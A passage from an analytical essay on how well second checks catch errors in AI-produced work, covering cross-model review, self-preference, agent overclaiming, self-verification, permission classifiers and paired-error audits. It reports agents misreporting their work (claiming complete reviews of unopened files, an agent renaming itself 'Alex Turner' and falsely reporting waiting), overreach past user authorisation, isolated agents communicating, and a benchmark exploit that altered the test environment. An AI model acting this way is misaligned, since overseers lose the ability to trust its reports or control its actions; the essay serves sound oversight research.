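The model did worse when asked to look again in the same conversation. Its second review scored 21.7, the only result that differed significantly from a single review in a new conversation.

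A new conversation also did little to change which errors the model found. Self-reviews and fresh reviews shared about 60% of their combined findings, while two fresh reviews shared 52%. A model apparently has much the same weaknesses in a new conversation.

### Bringing in a different model

Song also had GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, review the work. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at about 32, but not significantly higher than the 28.6 Claude scored in a new conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0 when given the original request and 27.0 without it. So a different model is not automatically a better reviewer than the model that wrote the work.

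The value of double-checking depends more on how many errors the second review catches that the first missed. Song compared pairs of reviews, each done in a new conversation without the original request. The comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews leaves out one piece of work because a session failed.

| Two reviews | Seeded errors caught by at least one |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
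| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, same 145 errors | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair caught significantly more errors than two Claude reviews (adjusted p = 0.006). But it caught only six more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, and that difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 2.1 percentage points worse to 10.3 better).

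The mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews could therefore have two explanations. GPT-5.4 may miss different kinds of error than Claude does, or it may be a better reviewer of this material. The first Claude review caught 56 errors and missed 94. Of those 94, a second Claude review caught 8 and GPT-5.4 caught 29. But the second Claude review caught at most 37 errors in total, compared with GPT-5.4's 64. A reviewer that catches more errors overall will usually catch more of the errors the first review missed, even if it finds the same kinds of error hard.

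If the benefit came mainly from using two different models, the mixed pair should clearly beat two reviews by the stronger model. Song's data don't show this. A better test would have each model write half of the work and both models review all of it. If each caught more errors in the other's work than in its own, a difference in general ability could not explain the result.

Some results suggest that the models have different weak spots. Claude and GPT-5.4 shared 46% of their combined findings, compared with 52% for two Claude reviews. On tutorials, every arrangement with an outside model scored higher than every arrangement with Claude alone, but on code, Claude in a new conversation scored highest. Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

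The two models' misses were still far from independent. Claude and GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the errors, but would have caught about 64% if their misses had been independent. The joint-miss formula gives a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added as a third reviewer, caught only two more errors, as one might expect given that models from different companies make correlated mistakes on judging panels.

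An outside model can also raise false alarms. In at least 136 cases, an outside reviewer seems to have reported that a real tool or feature did not exist. A keyword search found these cases, and nobody checked them by hand, so the number is approximate.

### Problems with Song's data

Song discloses several weaknesses in the data. The Claude reviews have no raw output, because the session that ran them copied the results into files. In one run of self-reviews, 92% of the problem descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the files. Song excluded that run, as well as 14 failed reviews by outside models, and regards the remaining Claude records as unverified.

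The scoring may also have favoured one side. The matching program checked reviews against Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have missed some errors that Claude found. It could also credit a reviewer for naming the right line without identifying the error. If a reviewer found a real defect that nobody had planted, the scoring counted it as a false alarm. Song did not check the program's matches by hand.

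GPT-5.4 ran inside a tool that could read files in its working folder, and Song has no record of which folder that was. None of GPT-5.4's reviews mentions the answer key, but the model could still have had access to it.

The 56.7% is also the mixed pair's highest result. Depending on which runs Song paired, the mixed pair caught between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and two Claude reviews caught between 30.0% and 42.7%. The mixed pair was ahead in every combination, although the combinations reuse the same few reviews. Song also made the comparison using published results from older models, where replacing one of two same-model reviews with another model's review made no detectable difference (0.5 points, interval −1.2 to 2.2).

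I would trust the direction of Song's main result more than its size, and neither shows why the second model helped.

### Whether a model accepts its own mistakes

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating a model's general ability from how it treats its own errors. It tested six small, freely downloadable models on questions about medical images, such as where an abnormality is or how many there are. Each model answered the questions and then judged its own answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

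That figure could simply mean that the models accept almost anything. To find out, Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had every model judge all of them, so any acceptance among the 122,364 judgements was a mistake. The models worked in new conversations with the same prompt and were not told who had written each answer.

Suppose a model accepts 80% of its own wrong answers. If it accepts 80% of other models' wrong answers too, it is just lenient. If other models also accept 80% of its wrong answers, those answers may just be unusually convincing. Every model judges every other model's errors as well as its own, so the analysis can estimate how lenient each judge is and how convincing each writer's errors are. It then measures how much more often a judge accepts its own errors than those two factors predict.

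All six models were more likely to accept their own errors. The odds ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53, where 1 means no difference. A model that would otherwise accept half of a set of wrong answers would accept 70% of them at an odds ratio of 2.32, and about 90% at 8.53.

The effect appeared even though the models worked in new conversations and were not told who had written the answers. This makes Song's weak result for new conversations less surprising. The models may miss the same errors when reviewing as when writing, or they may respond to a familiar style. Jin and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right.

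They tested whether the models prefer their own answers, right or wrong. On 1,200 answers, half of them correct, the models favoured their own work in both cases, but the preference was on average 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers (interval 2.2 to 12.0). The gap was 26 points for one model, close to zero for two others and in the opposite direction for another. MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio in the main experiment, favoured its own correct and incorrect answers about equally. In some models, a general preference for their own answers may therefore explain much of the effect. Either kind of preference is a problem for checking, since a checker has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

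### Hiding the answer from the same model

One possible remedy is to make the model answer the question again without seeing its first answer. This makes the second attempt procedurally independent, but when Jin and colleagues tried it on questions that models had got wrong, the models usually made the same mistake again. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. In a separate analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new answers were correct.

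A narrower question worked better. In MirageCheck, the researchers' method, the model answers the question again and identifies which visible detail would decide between the old and new answers. A fresh session looks for that detail without seeing either answer. Another step then selects the answer that the observation supports, with no information about which answer came first.

This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to 39.5%, compared with 58.9% for the best alternative method. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, rose from 57.8% to 61.2%, still not far above the 50% a coin toss would achieve.

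A smaller experiment suggests why the narrower question helped. Models judged statements about whether a marked area was left or right of an image's centre, or above or below it. They were correct in 57% of attempts when given the coordinate that settled the question, 48% with no extra information, and 44% with a true but irrelevant coordinate. Extra information seems to help a reviewer when it bears directly on the possible error.

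All six models were small and initially answered only about 41% of the questions correctly. Larger models may be better at recognising their mistakes, so the odds ratios should not be applied to them.

### What the reviewer hears about the writer

Information can also make a reviewer worse. *Counting the Bandages* found that a false claim about a writer's reliability reduces checking, and it shows how this happens. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received drafts containing nine financial figures and could look up the correct value of each. Its instructions set the time lost at 3 minutes for a lookup and 10 hours for an error that reached the client.

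Checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes, while skipping the check loses, on average, 600 minutes multiplied by the chance of an error. A full check is therefore worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

The reviewer roughly followed this rule. When correctly told that 2% of drafts contained an error, it checked nothing in three-quarters of its reviews. When correctly told that the rate was 10% or more, it always checked everything. It almost never checked only some of the figures, even though a single lookup caught about a third of the seeded errors.

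The table breaks down the results of the test of the false claim, in which 12 of 40 drafts contained an error. In the last row, the warning to the reviewer was to treat claims about the writer's record as unverified.

| What the reviewer heard | Average lookups per draft | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, 30% | 9.0 | 0 of 12 |
| False rate, 3% | 1.9 | 9 of 12 |
| False rate, 3%, with the warning | 2.1 | 7 of 12 |

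In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified but checked nothing.

The reviewer corrected an error whenever it looked up a figure that exposed it, so every missed error came from a review that had not looked up the relevant figure. In the medical-image experiment, by contrast, the models had the whole image in front of them and still accepted wrong answers. Making a reviewer look at more evidence would help with the first problem but might do little for the second.

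The result resembles what happens when people rely on a partner, but the causes may differ. In the Berlin inspection experiments, people checked less after a partner had proved reliable, but they did not find fewer flaws when merely told that an earlier inspector was highly experienced. The AI reviewer changed its behaviour because of one number in its instructions. It also had explicit prices that made skipping the check look sensible. Boredom, fatigue and the feeling that somebody else is responsible can affect people, but nothing in the AI experiment suggests they explain the reviewer's behaviour.

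*Counting the Bandages* compares its result with an experiment on management consultants. On a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants working without AI took about 38 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 26 to 31 minutes and were right 60% to 71% of the time. The published results cannot show whether the consultants with GPT-4 trusted it too much or thought that a mistake in an experiment did not matter enough to justify more checking.

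Leaving out a misleading claim may work better than warning the reviewer about it. *Counting the Bandages* cites a 2026 study of AI code review in which removing misleading descriptions restored the reviewer's ability to find problems. In the paper's own experiment, a reviewer that was told nothing about the writer's record checked every figure in all 20 drafts. It correctly found no errors, but drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model do the work alone. Telling the reviewer about the writer's record can therefore save money when the record is true, but it can remove most of the review's protection if the record is false.

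This was one model doing one kind of task, with the costs written into its instructions. A reviewer that wasn't given the costs might react less strongly to the same false claim.

### When the reviewer cannot judge the work

Independence is useless if the reviewer cannot tell good work from bad. A reviewer that decided by coin toss would be independent of the writer's mistakes. It would catch half of all errors, but it would also reject half of all sound work, so its objections would carry no information about the work's quality.

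*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests AI models on choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task where ability seems to be the main limit. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

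The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 was narrowly above chance. Almost every other model was statistically indistinguishable from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

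Some of the models' mistakes had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability that one was better by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also paid too much attention to the question that had prompted a proposal, even though they, like the researchers, were told not to focus on it. Baig and colleagues found that removing this question improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. In Song's experiment, withholding the original request raised the scores of the two Gemini models by 2 to 3 points but made no difference to GPT-5.4's. Neither result is strong, but both suggest that a reviewer may judge some work better without seeing the request that prompted it.

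The 77% figure for people is also an estimate. Another researcher had scored both proposals in only 50 of the 92 pairs, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the original rater. Agreement on those 50 pairs was 83%.

The test measures agreement with experts, not whether a proposal would lead to good research. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. One reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A model that disagrees with the researchers could therefore sometimes be right. But it is not yet a dependable second opinion if its preference changes when the proposals swap places.

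## Checking what an agent says it did

An AI that compares two research proposals can read both in full. An agent, which uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, often leaves its results elsewhere, such as in a database or a computer network, so the checker may see only the agent's report of them. The agent also changes what the checker has to examine, so an observation that was accurate at one step may be out of date by the next.

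*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, so anyone who read only those reports would have blamed the delay on a slow colleague.

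### Files the agent never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' final reports with logs of what they had done. Twelve models worked on up to five tasks, such as a security audit, that each required reviewing a set of files. The files were small enough for every model to take in at once. An agent got credit for opening a file if even one line unique to that file had reached it. The researchers also planted defects in the files.

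| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and said so | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Skipped files without mentioning it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Skipped files but claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Agents skipped files in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs were misleading. Agents admitted a gap in 152 runs. They had opened every file in only 37% of the remaining runs, so most reports that mentioned no gap described an incomplete review.

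Most of the missed defects were in material the agent had not fully read. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* missed errors only when it had not looked up the relevant figure. In both cases, a log of what the reviewer opened would have been more informative than its conclusion.

Dividing the work among several agents improved coverage but did not make reports more honest. In a further experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required the main agent to delegate parts of the review to other agents. More runs then covered every file, but when a review was still incomplete, the report did not disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

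These rates come from demanding tasks, because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. Misleading reports seem to be much rarer in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 real transcripts, found that agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions, though this figure leaves out milder cases.

### When the agent checks its own work

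Agents usually check their work before they finish. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. For each run, the researchers identified the first complete solution, recreated it in a fresh copy of the environment and ran the official tests on it, so they could compare the results with the agent's own verdict.

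The agents checked their first solution 99.5% of the time. When a check found an error, the solution was wrong in 92.7% of cases. But the checks detected only 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.4% of those. When a check found no error, the solution was correct just 51.5% of the time.

That last figure is low partly because most first solutions were wrong. The averages imply that about 31 of every 100 first solutions were correct and 69 were wrong. The agents would detect about 42 of the wrong solutions and repair about 21 of those. The other 27 wrong solutions would pass, along with 28 correct ones. A pass therefore raises the chance that a solution is correct from about 31% to just over 50%, which is useful but gives far less assurance than the word "checked" suggests.

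Checking and repairing still raised accuracy by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first solution and the final one. No second agent checked the same solutions, so the experiment cannot show how many of the missed errors one would have caught. A second agent might do better, because models tend to accept their own mistakes.

An agent can also go wrong by trusting a faulty tool. In *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026), two Claude models solved 31 mathematics problems with tools such as calculators. A hidden program replaced one tool result per problem with a plausible wrong one.

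| Checking rule | Claude Haiku 4.5 correct | Claude Sonnet 5 correct |
|---|---|---|
| No added check | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Must reconsider before finishing | 100% | 100% |
| May ask a fresh copy of the model | 79.3% | 80.0% |

Without the false results or any added check, both models answered every graded problem correctly. The fresh copy was the more independent checker because it saw the problem and the disputed result but not the first model's reasoning. But the agents consulted it in only 7 of 54 trials. They answered correctly in all seven, perhaps because they asked for help when an error was already easy to spot. This comparison therefore shows the value of requiring a check, but not which kind of check is better.

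The perfect scores probably overstate what reconsidering can do. Each false result appeared only once, so an agent could get the right answer by repeating the calculation, and this happened in 11 of the 55 trials with mandatory reconsideration. The problems were also easy enough for the models to solve without tools. If a tool were permanently faulty and the problem were harder, repeating the calculation would not expose the error, because both runs would share the same fault (a common-mode failure).

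Agents may also ignore evidence they already have. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. The sample excludes runs in which agents noticed a mistake and recovered, and an AI model annotated the runs, so the figures do not measure how often agents overlook such evidence in general. Still, a second checker could search the log for anything that contradicts the agent's conclusion.

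### Who collects the evidence

A second checker can do little if the evidence is misleading. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) tested this problem in small computer networks. AI agents changed the settings of routers, the devices that direct traffic. A separate program then took readings from the routers and logged the source and time of each reading in records the agents could not alter.

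In 45 trials, 32 sets of changes worked and 13 did not. A checker that saw only the commands and their immediate results could not confirm any of the 32 successes. With readings taken after the changes, the system accepted all 32 and rejected all 13 failures.

The readings also needed a reliable record of their origin. The researchers prepared 27 dossiers of readings that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, had replaced other records or predated a fault. A check of the contents alone accepted all 27, but fixed rules about the source and time of each reading rejected them all.

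The researchers then tested whether AI verifiers could spot defects that those rules did not cover. They took six sound dossiers and made four altered versions of each, all with defects visible in the dossier. One version had an outdated snapshot, one credited a reading to a command that was not on the approved list, one included a reading that a later one contradicted, and one passed off a summary as raw output.

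| Checker | Sound dossiers accepted | Altered dossiers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex Spark | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 |
| Fixed rules for these four defects | 6 of 6 | 0 of 24 |

Each AI verifier examined every dossier three times and accepted it every time. The second verifier therefore added nothing, and the verifiers' consistency and agreement with each other could have given false reassurance. Both models came from OpenAI, and other models might do better.

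The researchers had written the rules for these four types of defect, so the rules' perfect score doesn't show that they would catch a fifth. It makes sense to write a rule for any defect that somebody can define exactly, and not to assume that an AI verifier will catch the rest. Zhang, Huang and Qiu conclude that the benefit of their AI verifier "remains unproven".

Using separate agents also helps only if they really are separate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another.

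### Tests that agents write

An automatic test can examine the result without relying on the agent's report. But agents now write many of these tests, and the tests can be wrong too. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write tests for 222 tasks, then ran the tests on solutions known to be right or wrong. Depending on the model, the tests rejected 79% to 96% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the right ones.

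The high rejection rates are partly misleading because some tests failed every solution, right or wrong. In the records the researchers analysed in detail, these tests produced 88% to 96% of the wrongful rejections.

In one example, which involved a request for a credit card, GPT-6-astra wrote a test with a list of permitted operations. The list left out a harmless lookup, so the test rejected all nine correct solutions. The model had tried the test on its own solution, but that solution also left out the lookup, and it failed for another reason. The model submitted the test without ever having a correct solution pass it.

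Tests written by people have faults too. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks because the official tests were defective. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems. They dropped 35 of those 37 because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Luo and colleagues used the official tests from TerminalBench 2.1 to decide which solutions were correct. If that version has similar faults, some of their figures could be wrong.

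In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe similar problems in SWE-bench, a popular set of programming tasks. Ninety-three developers screened 1,699 of the tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. Of 500 tasks drawn from those that passed the screening, 26 still had tests that accepted wrong solutions. One exploit scored 100% on these 500 tasks without solving any of them, because the agent could modify the environment in which the tests ran.

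Veritas, a system for generating tests, prioritizes evidence that is harder to fake. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so, but the database will show whether the booking still exists. When the agent's messages and the final state of the database are both relevant to a requirement, Veritas instructs the model writing the test to rely on the database.

Its tests agreed with the official verdicts more closely than tests from seven other systems using the same model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.79 on customer-service tasks but only 0.47 on Terminal-Bench. As in VerifierBench, the generated tests erred mainly by rejecting correct work. The two papers share several authors, so their findings are not fully independent.

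### People reviewing more code than before

People often serve as the second check on agents' work, but agents can produce code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set a goal of doubling their output with AI. Ten months later, code changes per developer had roughly doubled, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones had not risen.

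However, the share of code changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment.

The steady reversal rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but a weak measure of how many errors got through. Developers reverse a change only when someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. The rate misses undiscovered defects, problems that developers fix with another change, and code that works but will be hard to maintain. It also does not count incidents that faulty code causes.

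He and colleagues also looked for follow-up repairs. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same codebase, but they could not tell whether a fix touched the same files as the original change. They estimate that, at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, bug fixes per developer had risen 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. They could not determine from the data whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

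Human reviewers are also commenting less elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes at 224 organisations. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes that showed signs of AI use and to 46% for the rest. AI may not be the only cause, since comments fell in both groups, but some changes in the second group could have involved AI without showing signs of it.

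### People approving each action

Reviewing the finished code does not reveal everything an agent did, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any sign in the code. Many coding agents therefore ask for permission before they run certain commands.

Developers who review code carefully do not always give the same care to an agent's requests to approve actions. In a survey of 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who did not, so awareness of the risk does not seem to be enough to prevent it.

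An agent's requests for approval can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 incident reports partly to failures of user review. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

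Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless. Testing that requires planting errors and seeing whether users catch them, as with the FBI's fingerprint verifiers.

Anthropic compared human and AI checks of the same commands in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also gave the commands to a classifier, an AI system that decides whether to allow or block each action. The classifier blocked 89% of them. The published totals are enough to work out how often the testers and the classifier missed the same command.

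| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, both would have missed about 100 of the same commands, close to the actual 110. The joint-miss formula gives a correlation of only about 0.1. This near-independence helped little because the testers approved almost everything. They caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so adding a person would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

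Testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly suggests that repeated approvals may come more from fatigue and pressure to deliver than from growing trust.

These figures may underestimate how careful developers are with their own work, because the testers used a test environment where a mistake could not harm their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default.

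### What Anthropic's classifier sees

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the classifier. The system automatically allowed some low-risk actions, such as reading files and editing files within the project. For other actions, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's past and proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools had returned.

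Anthropic hid the agent's explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to approve something. It hid the tool results because a web page or file might contain instructions planted by an attacker. Including both made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Hiding the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

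Withholding information from the classifier can make the agent's actions harder to check. If the agent wants to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up.

The classifier worked in two stages. A fast filter flagged anything suspicious, and a slower stage then reconsidered only the flagged actions.

| Type of action | Fast filter | Both stages |
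|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 tested) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real unauthorised actions missed (52 tested) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Simulated data leaks missed (1,000 tested) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage could clear an action that the first had flagged but could not flag a new one, so the system blocked an action only if both stages flagged it. This rule reduced false alarms but increased misses, as it would with any pair of checkers. The 17% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

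In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites another test in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. A second classifier might not help much in such cases, because it would also lack information about what the user meant.

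Anthropic strengthened the classifier after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with simulated attacks, and the classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice can be sound even though the testers did so badly, because a person who reviews one important change may be far more careful than someone answering the fiftieth request of the day. Claude Code users do reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, although a plan may give them more to disagree with than a single command does.

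## Designing and measuring an independent second check

Because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands, the Claude Code experiment could show how little a person added to the classifier. Their separate scores alone would not have shown this. Measuring what a second checker adds requires giving both checkers the same cases and counting the errors that both miss.

### Counting joint misses

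*Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes that hospitals run a "paired-error audit" before they adopt a language model. A clinician records a diagnosis and a plan without seeing the model's answer. A fixed version of the model then works from the same information, and evaluators score both against a standard they chose in advance. Each case falls into one of four groups: both right, both wrong, only the clinician wrong (an error the model might prevent), or only the model wrong (an error the model might introduce).

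The same method works for reviewers of documents or code. Suppose someone plants 200 errors and gives the material to two checkers, A and B, who work separately.

| | B caught | B missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caught | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| A missed | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Of the 200 errors, A misses 20% and B misses 25%. If their misses were independent, 200 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 10 errors would get past both, but 30 do. B misses 75% of the errors that get past A (95% confidence interval about 60% to 86%), compared with 25% of all errors. The joint-miss formula gives a correlation of about 0.58 between their misses.

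Accuracy figures of 80% for A and 75% for B are consistent with any number of errors that both miss, from 0 to 40. The pair would catch every error if that number were 0, but B would add nothing if it were 40. In this example, B raises the share of errors caught from 80% to 85%, while someone who multiplied the miss rates would expect 95%. A checker less accurate than B could be a better partner for A. If checker C missed 80 of the 200 errors but only 10 of the 40 that A missed, A and C together would catch 95%.

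The precision of the 75% figure depends on how many errors A missed, not on how many were planted. If A had missed only 10 of the 200 and B had missed 8 of those, the interval would run from 49% to 94%. A better first checker therefore requires a larger audit for the same precision.

An audit of real cases needs a very large sample to show whether a clinician and a model make errors independently. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* suggests, as an example, rejecting a model if it and the clinician are both wrong more than 1.2 times as often as independence predicts. The audit is inconclusive if the confidence interval includes that limit. With the paper's illustrative error rates of 9.5% for the clinician and 7.5% for the model, a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could get experts to settle the right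 answer in 20,000 cases. A smaller audit can be informative if errors are planted in the cases, provided that they are about as hard to find as real ones. The audit also needs plenty of cases without errors, to expose a checker that misses nothing because it flags everything.

An audit of people working without the model measures which errors the model could catch, but not which of its answers people will accept. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* therefore recommends a second round in which clinicians use the model. It also recommends a new audit after any important update, because a model can become more accurate on average while its remaining errors shift towards the cases that clinicians also get wrong. All this is still a proposal, and when the paper appeared, nobody seemed to have published such a breakdown for a language model on a hospital's own cases.

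### Six conditions for a useful second check

An audit shows whether two checkers fail together but not what to change if they do. Six conditions seem to matter most, and the table gives a judgement of how well the evidence supports each one.

| Condition | A case that supports it | Strength of the evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each checker records an answer before seeing the other's | Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time after seeing a correct suggestion and 45.5% after a wrong one | Strong that a visible answer sways people, moderate that hiding it catches more errors in real work | More disagreements to settle, and about five extra minutes per set of medicines in the nurse trial |
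| Each checker goes to the source | Two programs both found 932 contradictions between satellite catalogues, instead of about 220, because they shared a list of codes | Strong in principle, since nobody can expose a wrong input by reusing it, but this was one project | Time to read the source again |
| The checkers use different methods or models | Votes among three programs achieved 44% of the possible gain with different AI models and 27% with one model | Moderate, because different models usually help but only modestly | A second system, which may be worse than the first |
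| Each checker is individually accountable | People monitoring a machine found 25% fewer failures when they expected only a team evaluation than when they worked alone | Moderate in the laboratory, weak elsewhere, since making pilots accountable had no significant effect | Somebody has to record and score each person's checks |
| The checker has enough skill and time | Most AI models did no better than chance at picking the better of two research proposals | Strong for skill, weaker for how much time is enough | Experts are scarce, and careful checks are slow |
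| Arbitration is fair to both | An AI reader helped to flag 73 more later cancers than a second person did, but only 10 more remained after arbitration | Strong that arbitration can waste a good second check, weak on how to prevent it | Arbitrations rose by 142% at one London service |

Access to the source looks like the best place to start because it has such a large effect. AI agents reviewing files caught most of the planted defects in lines they had read and almost none in lines they hadn't, a bigger difference than any change of model produced.

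If the organisation can choose its second checker, pairing a person with a model is probably better than pairing two models. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2025 study in which physicians and language models diagnosed the same 2,133 written cases. The physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another.

A person acting as the second check has to be able to judge the work. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people with no training in data analysis use ChatGPT to make and interpret charts. The participants did little checking and were poorly placed to do more. They had the data file, but the AI had also made the chart they would have used to check its interpretation.

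### Where the conditions conflict

Hiding the first checker's reasoning stops it from persuading the second, but the reasoning may contain facts that the second checker needs. Anthropic's classifier, for example, sometimes cannot tell whether a coding agent looked something up or made it up. A reasonable compromise is to hide conclusions and arguments but supply the raw evidence, and to reveal any further context only after the checker has recorded an answer. The FBI similarly requires examiners to document a crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's print. Anthropic could not simply hand over the raw evidence, though, because it might contain planted instructions.

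The checker who differs most from the first may also be the least competent. To weigh difference against competence, an organisation can test several candidates on the errors the first checker missed, as in the example with B and C.

Accountability can distort checking too. If managers count only missed errors, checkers are safest objecting to almost everything, so managers have to count false alarms as well.

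Arbitrators face a different problem because they must see both answers to settle a disagreement. Hiding which answer came from the AI would prevent them from dismissing it just because a machine produced it, but would also deprive them of useful information if the AI raises more false alarms than people do. I would hide the source until they have made their first decision and then reveal it, but none of the breast-screening studies tested that.

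### Why people miss rare errors

A checker who meets all these conditions will probably still miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment with artificial baggage images in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also show the effect.

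When people rarely see a target, they look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also become less willing to report a target, which reduces both false alarms and correct detections.

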